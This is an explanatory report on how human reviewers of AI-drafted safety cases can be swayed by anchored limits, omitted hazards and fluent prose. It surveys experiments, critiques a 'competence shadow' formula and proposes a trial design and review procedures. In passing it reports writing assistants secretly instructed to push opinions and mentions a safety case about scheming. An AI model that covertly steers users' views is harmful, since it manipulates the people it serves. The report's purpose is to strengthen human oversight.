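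In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers had less confidence in answers that came with stated doubt, which supports part of this inference. Mentioning the limit casually in the summary could also make readers more likely to accept it later. *Illusory implications* describes findings that people rate statements as truer after encountering them incidentally, though these findings don't come from work on technical documents. The number may also act as an anchor.

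Rewriting can also remove the words that limit a claim. Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical notation, and the meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them. One claim lost the phrase "necessary to support safe operations". Translation into logic removes more than ordinary editing would, but a model that smooths prose could drop the same kind of qualification. Bloomfield also lists the hypothesis that editorial problems can lead to "Eureka moments". A reviewer who stops to work out a clumsy sentence may discover that its author had not thought the point through.

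If a draft omits an alternative, such as theft of the model, it has no wording about that alternative for the reviewer to find smooth or awkward, so processing fluency can't directly make the omission feel true. Fluent prose could hide the omission only by making the whole document seem complete. The closest evidence is that Kim and colleagues found participants asked fewer follow-up questions when a wrong answer came with an explanation. A reviewer who feels that the draft has answered her questions has less reason to ask what it left out.

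## How reading a draft first narrows what reviewers consider

Even a poorly written draft can influence a reviewer. If she reads it before thinking about the system herself, she may start from the draft's limits when considering what the limits should be, and look for hazards only in the areas it covers. Psychologists were studying two relevant effects long before language models existed. Anchoring is the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a first value or framing. The default effect is the tendency to keep whatever option applies if one does nothing.

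### Anchors, defaults and the 20% limit

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question.

Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them set the prosecutor's demand by rolling dice that were loaded to total 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight.

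One explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a reviewer would consider any limit between 4% and 12% defensible for the invented cyber test. If the draft proposes 20%, she adjusts down and stops at 12%, but if it proposes 1%, she adjusts up and stops at 4%. She uses her knowledge both times, yet the first limit is three times the second.

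Researchers often measure the pull of advice by its weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the pathology experiment on tumour cells, cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help moved about 54% of the way. The pathologists gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but their own estimate still counted for slightly more. Pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

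The pathology result is weaker evidence of anchoring than the dice experiment. Advice can contain real information, and moving halfway towards it is sensible if it is as accurate as a person's own estimate and its errors are independent. The pathologists did become more accurate overall. Rosbach and colleagues also had no group that estimated twice without AI, and second estimates might have moved partly towards the AI's figures anyway, because the pathologists and the AI were looking at the same tissue.

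A limit in a safety case may contain much less information than a count of tumour cells. Suppose a reviewer would have chosen 5% on her own and the draft proposes 20%. If she gives the draft's figure a weight of 0.3, she ends at 9.5%, and with a weight of 0.54 she ends at about 13%. If the language model took the 20% from a template, a number that nobody chose for this system has roughly doubled her limit in the first case and more than doubled it in the second.

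A reviewer usually has to approve or challenge the number in the draft rather than supply her own, which makes the draft's number a default. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed.

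A reviewer can keep the 20% limit by doing nothing. To change it, she has to write an objection, defend it and perhaps propose a better figure. However, a default may affect reviewers less than it affects people answering a question about organ donation, because reviewers have a duty to object.

### Hazards missing from a list

The classic experiment closest to reading a draft's list of hazards used fault trees, which are diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". The participants estimated how many failures belonged under each branch. Other participants did the same with a version that left out three major branches.

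If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures there. Those who saw the shortened tree put only 14% there, when they should have put about 47%. Experienced mechanics did better, but their "other" category still grew only half as much as it should have.

The mechanics' result is more worrying for safety review because the mechanics knew the missing causes well. Similarly, a reviewer might know that someone could steal an AI model and still think that a list of nine hazards that omitted theft was nearly complete. A safety case may not even have an "other" branch to prompt the reviewer to consider what is missing.

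Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split in two. A draft that covers biological misuse in four separate entries could therefore make biology seem a larger share of the risk than a draft that covers it in one.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the missing-branch effect:

- Availability: the missing causes don't come to mind.
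- Ambiguity: people assign a missing cause to a branch that is still there, as a reviewer might assume that "misuse" covers theft.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity could add to it. A remedy such as telling a reviewer that a language model wrote the list might make the list less credible, but it would not make the reviewer think of theft.

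### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on co-writing show how a language model can influence what people choose to write about as well as their opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on GPT-3 (now a very old model), that suggested continuations whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue one side.

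People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations.

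Laziness explains only part of the assistant's influence on what participants wrote. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. The influence was greatest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also appeared among those who took four to six minutes. Even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30% of participants recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced.

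*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 1,291 of these sessions and interviewed 19 new participants. Its numbers therefore do not independently confirm the earlier results, but they add detail about topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97. If 20% of people would normally mention cyberbullying, for example, that would raise the figure to about 50%. The odds of writing about the topic in one's own words also rose, by a factor of 1.65.

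These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever a person had typed. Someone who began writing about bullying was likely to get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, and people with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

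The interviews suggest how this happens. According to Bhat and colleagues, writers stopped asking what they thought and started asking whether they agreed with the suggestion, and it was easy to agree. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others disliked a suggestion and argued against it, which still kept them on its topic. Similarly, a reviewer who spends an hour disputing the 20% limit for cyberattacks doesn't spend that hour considering other risks.

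Warning people about an assistant's bias may not help much. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, found in two later experiments with 2,582 people that attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, on topics including the death penalty and voting by people convicted of serious crimes. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants were unaware of the change, and explaining the bias to them before or after the exercise did not reduce the shift.

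A complete draft might influence people more than autocomplete does. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that longer suggestions affect people's opinions more. But in all these experiments the participants were writing, and people can persuade themselves by putting an argument in their own words. The results therefore apply more directly to an engineer who edits a model's draft than to the reviewer who later reads it. In the interviews, people often changed a suggestion's wording but kept its ideas. An engineer who did this could sincerely tell the reviewer that the scope and limits were her own.

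The researchers also designed their assistants to be one-sided. A language model drafting a safety case might not be one-sided, although a developer who asks for an argument that its system is safe is asking for only one side.

### The Competence Shadow

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, turned these concerns into a mathematical model. Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, is concerned with hazard analysis for machines such as humanoid robots that look after elderly people. His "competence shadow" is the set of hazards that people fail to consider because they have seen an AI's analysis. He identifies four mechanisms:

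- Scope framing: people look for the kinds of hazard that the AI listed. If the AI concentrates on collisions and mechanical faults, they may not think of a user with dementia who doesn't respond to a warning signal.
- Attention allocation: checking the AI's entries is a limited task with visible progress, while searching for missing ones is open-ended, so people do more of the checking.
- Confidence asymmetry: a person who thinks of a hazard that the AI did not mention doubts herself and may drop it.
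- Time compression: managers see the AI produce an analysis in minutes and give people less time.

Siddique measures quality by the share of all safety issues that the final analysis contains. Let *a* be the share that the AI finds and *h* the share that one person finds working alone. Let *f* be the combined effect of the first three mechanisms and *t* the effect of time compression. If the AI works first and *k* people then review its analysis, the expected share found is

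*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × [1 − (1 − *f* × *t* × *h*)^*k*].

The first term is the share of issues the AI finds. The second is the share it misses, multiplied by the chance that at least one reviewer finds a missed issue. With one reviewer, the formula simplifies to *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *t* × *h*.

In Siddique's example, the reviewer finds 85% of issues alone and the AI finds 65%. Scope framing multiplies the reviewer's ability to find the remaining issues by 0.8, attention allocation by 0.3 and confidence asymmetry by 0.7, for a combined factor *f* of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Time compression, as when a manager cuts 40 hours of analysis to 24, multiplies that ability by a further 0.6. The table covers 100 hazards, of which the AI misses 35.

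| Mechanism added | Factor | Found by the reviewer among the 35 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8 | 94.8 |
| Scope framing | 0.8 | 23.8 | 88.8 |
| Attention allocation | 0.3 | 7.1 | 72.1 |
| Confidence asymmetry | 0.7 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Time compression | 0.6 | 3.0 | 68.0 |

The reviewer adds three hazards to the AI's 65, but she would have added about 30 without any of these effects. The total of 68 is 17 fewer than the 85 she would have found with no AI. Attention allocation causes most of the loss.

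Siddique compares AI-first review with three other ways of dividing the work and calculates the percentage of issues that each of the three finds. In independent analysis, people and the AI work separately and a lead analyst combines their results (88%). In tool augmentation, people do all the safety reasoning and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards (84%). In human-first work, which Siddique calls human-initiated exploration, a person finishes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing (90%).

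### Checking the model's numbers

Siddique states that he chose the factors for illustration and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* allows a rough comparison. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time and kept it about 67% of the time, which is close to Siddique's 0.7. But that AI openly contradicted them, whereas a list that omits theft does not include a claim that theft is harmless.

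Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI's output. Bhat and colleagues estimated that people in the co-writing sessions spent at least 37 to 42 of roughly 250 seconds, or about 16%, evaluating suggestions. This is a minimum for a different task, so it neither supports nor refutes Siddique's estimate.

He also cites a field experiment in which AI help lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. He treats this as direct evidence that how people and AI divide the work determines whether AI helps. But as he describes it, the experiment compared different tasks, not different ways of dividing the same task.

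The model also assumes that a reviewer who spends 30% of her effort searching will find 30% as many of the missing hazards as she would with her full effort. She would probably find more, because searches usually find the easy items first. If she found the same fraction of the remaining hazards in each hour of searching, AI-first review would find about 71% of hazards instead of 68%, which is still well below 85%.

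One of the published results is simply wrong. Siddique states that AI-first review matches a person working alone once the AI finds at least 74% of issues. His own formula gives

(0.85 × (1 − 0.168 × 0.6)) / (1 − 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.836,

or about 84%. At 74%, AI-first review would find only about 76% of issues. The error makes AI-first review look easier to justify than it is under his assumptions.

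The published 20-point lead of independent analysis over AI-first review also rests on an uneven comparison, because the 88% for independent analysis comes from three analysts and the 68% for AI-first review from one. The lead is about 16 points when each method uses one person (about 84% against 68%) and about 15 points when each uses three (88% against about 73%).

Time compression makes a larger difference. Siddique includes it in the figure for AI-first work but not in those for independent and human-first work, although he writes that it affects both. The next table compares all the methods under the same conditions, with one person using each. In the last column, the person's own detection falls to 60% of its normal level.

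| Way of working | Published figure | One person, full time | One person, compressed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI-first review | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Independent analysis | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Tool augmentation | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Human-first work | 90% | 90% | 67% |

With full time, a person alone finds 15 points more than AI-first review. With compressed time, AI-first review finds 17 points more than a person alone and slightly outperforms human-first work. Whether the AI draft does harm therefore depends on why the reviewer has less time. If managers shorten the schedule because an AI wrote the draft, the harm from the lost time is partly due to the draft. If the reviewer would have had too little time anyway, the draft helps.

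The figures for independent analysis are also inconsistent. Adding an AI's findings to a person's cannot shorten the list, but the table has 84% for the combination and 85% for the person alone. The cause is that Siddique's formula for independent analysis excludes 12% of issues as blind spots that everyone shares, and his other formulas do not. Without that exclusion, independent analysis by one person would find 95% with full time and 83% with compressed time. Independent analysis beats AI-first review under every version of the calculation.

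Siddique also claims that an AI tool's effect depends "entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". This conflicts with his formula, in which AI-first review always finds at least as many issues as the AI did. If the AI found 90% of issues, AI-first review would find about 91% and easily beat a person working alone.

The formula needs the share of all hazards that the model found, and nobody knows what value is realistic. Siddique cites one study in which 64% of a language model's responses about hazards contained useful information, and another in which only 19% to 37% of generated scenarios were valid. These figures measure how much of the output was good. A model that correctly listed just two of a system's many hazards would score 100% on that measure, even though it had found only a small share of them.

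Even with better numbers, the model would cover only part of a safety case. It counts the hazards found and doesn't assess whether a limit of 20% is sound, so a reviewer can accept a bad limit without lowering the result. Siddique also assumes that reviewers keep every correct finding by the AI. If they wrongly discarded a tenth of them, the share of hazards found in AI-first review would drop from 68% to about 62%.

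If people search much less well after reading an AI's list, and the AI misses many hazards they would otherwise have found, reading its list first can leave them with a worse list than they would have made alone. Separate analyses avoid this loss. The model gives no reliable estimate of the loss's size, and nothing in the formula is specific to AI. A colleague who found 65% of hazards and circulated a list first would cause the same loss if reviewers reacted to it in the same way.

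### When a draft helps more than it harms

A draft can also remind people of things they would have missed. One participant in a study by Bhat and colleagues said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the assistant. A draft might likewise prompt a reviewer who specialises in cyberattacks to ask about biological misuse.

Siddique's approach makes it possible to compare this gain with the loss. Let *s* be the share of her normal ability that a reviewer keeps when she searches for hazards missing from the draft. She gains the hazards that the draft contains and she would have missed. She loses some of those that the draft omits and she would have found. If the draft's omissions and hers are independent, the gain is greater when

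*a* × (1 − *h*) > (1 − *a*) × *h* × (1 − *s*).

With Siddique's numbers, the reviewer gains about 10 hazards in every 100 that she would have missed alone, but misses about 27 that she would have found, so her total drops from 85 to 68. To find as many as she would without the draft, she would have to keep 67% of her normal ability to find what the draft missed, but with Siddique's factors she keeps 10%.

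When the draft finds more hazards than the reviewer would have found alone, reading it first always adds more hazards than it causes her to miss, even if she adds none of her own. Under the same harsh assumptions, a newcomer who finds 50% of hazards alone would find about 67% after reading the draft. This could be common in AI safety, where few reviewers have much experience. An expert who would have found 85% alone could miss more hazards as a result of reading the draft first.

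The independence assumption favours the draft. A language model is likely to list well-known hazards, which a competent reviewer would also think of. If all of the draft's 65 hazards were among the 85 the reviewer would find on her own, she would gain nothing by reading it and could overlook up to 20. Hazards also differ in severity, so finding ten more minor ones would not make up for overlooking the theft of the model.

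Reading a document first does not always narrow a reviewer's thinking as much as Siddique assumes. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case began by reading it and still noticed much that it left out, but they were looking for reasons to reject it and had about four person-months for the work. A reviewer who is given a week and asked for comments is in a much weaker position to notice omissions.

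She could also list the hazards herself before reading the draft, so that she could still use it as a reminder without it narrowing her first search. In Siddique's model, this order is better than reading the draft first only if she has enough time to do the first search properly. If time pressure reduces her detection equally under both orders, she must keep more than about 63% of her normal ability for searching first to be better.

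## Experiments on people checking AI-written documents

In the experiments closest to safety review, researchers give qualified people text written by a language model and count the mistakes they miss. None of these experiments involves a safety case, but they show how often trained people miss an error in fluent, mostly correct work when checking it is their job.

### Doctors checking messages to patients

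In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 practising primary-care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. Each doctor could edit 18 drafts before "sending" them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

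PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, the errors in two thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits. So for every error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the error in, which makes an edit history poor evidence that somebody checked the substance. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

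The study had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies or checked a colleague's, so it can't show whether the AI drafts made doctors more likely to miss the child's condition. It was also small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such doctors who would miss it runs from about 41% to 85%.

Of the drafts in these studies, the stomach-bug draft comes closest to bad framing. It attributed the child's symptoms to a stomach virus, and its advice on stomach viruses could have seemed reasonable to a doctor. To catch the error, a doctor had to go back to the parent's message and ask what else might explain the symptoms. Five of the 20 doctors did. The doctors had textbook signs of the actual condition in front of them, but a reviewer whose draft leaves out theft of the model may have nothing that points to theft.

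### Doctors checking clinical notes

Many clinics now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. *From authoring to editing* points out that this is safe only if the doctor is competent to review the draft and actually reviews it, and that the published evidence addresses neither condition. Researchers have mostly measured time saved and workload. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used such a tool for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them for errors. Such a study records the errors physicians noticed but can't measure how many they missed.

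*For the record*, a survey of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are probably easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often produces a nonsensical sentence. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper.

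### Programmers and experts checking AI output

Code is useful for studying review because an experimenter can plant a fault and prove that it is a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements in the task description. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

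Participants handed in code with 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unfixed. For 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.1 for fixed defects and 3.5 for missed ones. They also spent almost twice as long on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and a larger share of that time without typing. A reviewer's confidence in her verdict may therefore be less useful to a decision-maker than an account of what she checked.

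More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

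Many of the judgments in a safety case are not written down, unlike the requirements in a programming task. *EduPanel* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a safety case, because experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, where quality is a matter of degree and the reference ratings depend on human judgment. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which in signal detection theory corresponds to a discrimination (*d′*) of about 1.1 and a leniency (*c*) of about 0.7. The experts could tell good assessments from bad ones to some extent but were reluctant to object.

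Experts caught 55% of planted errors that were four points off the right rating, but only 29% of those that were two points off. If reviewers of safety cases behave similarly, they will notice an absurd limit more often than one that is merely too generous. They may also keep their doubts after reading the AI's view, since the experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's.

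### What changes when reviewers know that AI was involved

People might have missed these errors in human-written work too. Several software engineering experiments isolate the effect of the stated author by changing only the label on the work.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labeled each piece as written with or without AI, and by a junior or senior author. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior author's work.

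Nearly all of these engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated authors who used AI as 9% less competent, and the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The label may matter less as people get used to the tools. But the Microsoft experiment measured ratings and comment counts, not how many of the planted bugs each engineer found. Its label also described a person using AI as an aid, and reviewers might respond differently to a safety case drafted entirely by a model.

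In Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues' *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 software practitioners read code while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not score whether participants found them.

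Only one of the labelling experiments measured an outcome close to the one that matters for safety review. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision, and the experiment varied the label and the code's complexity. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. However, the paper also mentions another study in which telling developers that a model wrote the code improved some of their checking and repairs.

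For people who work with AI daily, the content of the work probably matters more than the name on it. Complexity is different from polish, though, and there is little evidence on the effect of polish itself. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write about AI and code review, includes the complaint that reviewers approve code faster when it "looks professional". This is only an opinion, but it is worth testing.

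### The Stanford study of default judgments

AI can also make reviewers better at finding faults. A court may enter a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. This happens so often in American debt cases that court staff have only minutes to check each file. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 debt cases in which a Californian court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 37 contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment, and four had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

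The Stanford team built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, a language model picks out relevant quotations and tables from the filings, which average about 55 pages per case. After software confirms that the quoted text appears in the filings, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that links to the quotations.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate, a relative increase of 5.6% from about 88%, and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

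Students can become more accurate without catching more defects. Each group made 1,519 decisions about requirements, of which 105 concerned a real defect. The published rates imply that students without the assistant caught 81 of these defects and students with it caught 87. All of the improvement came from one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint, for which the number of defects caught rose from 11 to 18 out of 19. For the other six requirements together, the number fell from 70 to 69 out of 86.

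Most of the gain, about 68 of roughly 74 extra correct decisions, came from students no longer rejecting requirements that the creditor had met. They also missed slightly fewer defects, so they became better at telling good filings from bad ones, not just more lenient. They matched or beat the assistant's accuracy on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes. Worledge and colleagues caution that habits could change over weeks or months of use, and they plan a year-long study at the court.

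The Stanford study went much better than the doctors' review of messages. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but three features of the Stanford study may help explain its better result, and all three would be missing from the review of an AI-drafted safety case.

The students applied legal rules that were already set. For example, a creditor must sue within four years of the last payment, so a student only had to check the dates, not whether four years was the right limit. Courts do consider questions of that kind, and several judges were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules while the researchers worked, but that decision was for the judges, not the tool.

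Students could also check the assistant's quotations in seconds. Quotations would help a safety reviewer confirm a test score or a reference. They would help less with an embedded judgment such as a 20% limit, because an assistant could accurately quote the sentence that sets the limit without showing that the limit is justified.

Finally, the assistant in the Stanford study helped the reviewer by looking for gaps in documents that somebody else had written, and a student who disagreed with it could check the originals. When a model drafts a safety case for the developer, its output is the document under review. The Stanford result is therefore better evidence for giving reviewers their own AI tools than for trusting reviewers to check AI drafts.

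### How far the results carry over

No published experiment appears to have tested whether safety reviewers catch flaws in AI-drafted safety arguments. In related work, Yu and colleagues tested language models, not people, as reviewers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), on a method of hazard analysis, measures how many of a model's suggested hazards an engineer selects as valid, so a model would score perfectly if the engineer accepted everything.

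| Study | Known flaws missed | What people could check against | Transfer to safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 67% | The patient's message and medical knowledge | Moderate for factual errors and omitted alternatives, weak for thresholds |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 61% | A written list of requirements | Moderate for claims that the evidence does not meet, weak for framing |
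| *EduPanel* | 56% | Reference ratings of quality | Moderate for matters of degree, though the subject is remote |
| Worledge and colleagues | 17% with the assistant, 23% without | Statutes and filings | Good for checking rules and references, weak for choosing limits |

The percentages of errors missed depend on how hard the errors were to find, which the researchers controlled, so they are not estimates of what safety reviewers would miss. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another.

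A larger obstacle is that almost every study used errors with a known correction, which a disputable limit doesn't have. Even flaws introduced on purpose can be disputed. *Tampered ML* (2026) altered the designs of machine-learning studies to make them worse, then asked human validators to confirm the damage. It estimates that 86% of the altered items were valid. In most of the rest, the validators agreed that the method had changed but not that the new one was clearly worse. They saw a reasonable alternative, a trade-off, or a problem whose seriousness depended on unstated assumptions.

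Reviewers may miss questionable judgments more often than factual errors, since there is less to check a judgment against. They may instead challenge judgments more often, since experienced reviewers expect to argue about limits and may leave fact-checking to others. The existing studies can't show which is more common.

### A trial that could measure the effect

This design is illustrative, and its numbers are assumed. Every reviewer would receive the same short safety argument for an imaginary AI model, with the same evidence and 12 deliberate flaws, four each in framing, thresholds and judgments about whether the evidence is sufficient. For example, the argument might leave out the model's main use, set a safety threshold that a model known to be dangerous would pass, or base a claim about all attackers on three testers. The argument would also contain sound judgments, so that the experimenters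 could distinguish reviewers who spot flaws from those who object to everything.

Three things would vary:

- **Polish:** rough notes or smooth prose. The smooth version would have to keep every doubt and source in the notes, or the two groups would be reviewing different content.
- **Declared author:** a person or a language model. After the Microsoft result, the experimenters should also hold the person's apparent seniority constant.
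- **Order:** reading the draft first, or listing hazards and limits before opening it, with the same total time.

A panel of experts who took no part in the review would confirm beforehand that each flaw was real. The main outcome would be the share of flaws that reviewers challenged in writing, scored by people who did not know which version each reviewer had seen.

Suppose reviewers challenge 60% of the flaws in rough drafts, and the experimenters want to detect a fall to 45% in polished ones. By convention, they might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard normal curve. The number of judgments needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups under comparison, is

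*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170.

That would be enough if every judgment came from a different person. Twelve judgments by one reviewer contain less information than 12 by different reviewers, because a strict reviewer tends to be strict throughout. If the correlation between one reviewer's judgments is 0.1, the experimenters must multiply the number of judgments by

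1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1.

This gives 170 × 2.1 = 357 judgments per arm, or about 30 reviewers with 12 judgments each. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show:

| Assumption changed | Reviewers per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Challenges fall from 60% to 50%, not 45% | 67 |
| Correlation of 0.3, not 0.1 | 61 |
| Only the four threshold flaws count | 55 |

Adding more flaws would not help much. At a correlation of 0.1, the trial would need at least 17 reviewers per arm, no matter how many flaws each examined.

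The experimenters could test all three factors with 64 reviewers, rather than recruiting 60 new people for each factor. They would assign eight reviewers to each of the eight combinations, compare the 32 who saw polished prose with the 32 who saw rough notes, and then regroup the same 64 people by declared author and by order. To detect an interaction between factors, such as polish doing 15 points more harm when people read the draft first, the trial would need about four times as many reviewers, or roughly 240.

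Even 64 reviewers of AI safety cases may be hard to find, so the experimenters might recruit reviewers from aviation, nuclear power or medical devices. They would also have to keep the argument short, which would make omissions easier to notice than in a 500-page case. People who know that an experiment is testing their reviewing may also look harder for faults than they do at work.

Seeded flaws still test reviewers only on judgments that nearly all experts reject. To test them on a disputable limit without knowing the right answer, experimenters could vary the limit. Half the reviewers would read a draft with a limit of 5%, and half would read the same draft with a limit of 20%. Each reviewer would then state the highest limit they would accept. If the 20% group's answers were higher on average by more than chance would explain, the limit in the draft had influenced the reviewers.

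## Changing the order, time and accountability of review

Organisations that review AI-drafted safety cases have to choose a procedure before anyone runs such a trial. They can change what reviewers see first, what reviewers must do before approving a draft, what they are held accountable for and how long they have. Researchers have tested several of these changes on doctors, office workers and paid volunteers, but apparently never on reviewers of safety cases.

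### Writing down expectations before opening the draft

Before reading the draft, a reviewer can write a page or two on which system and uses the safety case should cover, which harms matter, what limits she would accept and what evidence would convince her. If she set a limit of 5% on the cyber test and the draft sets 20%, she can ask the developer about the difference. She may still move towards 20%, but she will know that she has moved and can ask herself why. If she listed theft of the model as a harm and the draft leaves it out, she can see the omission.

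The reviewer needs to know something about the system before she reads the safety argument, so the developer has to describe the model, its tools and its users separately. Even a short factual description involves some framing, so she still isn't fully independent of the developer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when reviewers see an AI's answers. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars used an AI tool to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a diagnosis first.

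The tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, a threshold its developers had chosen. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answers reported 25% and 40%. Some increase is natural, since higher confidence usually means a clearer X-ray, but the threshold had less influence on radiologists who had already judged for themselves.

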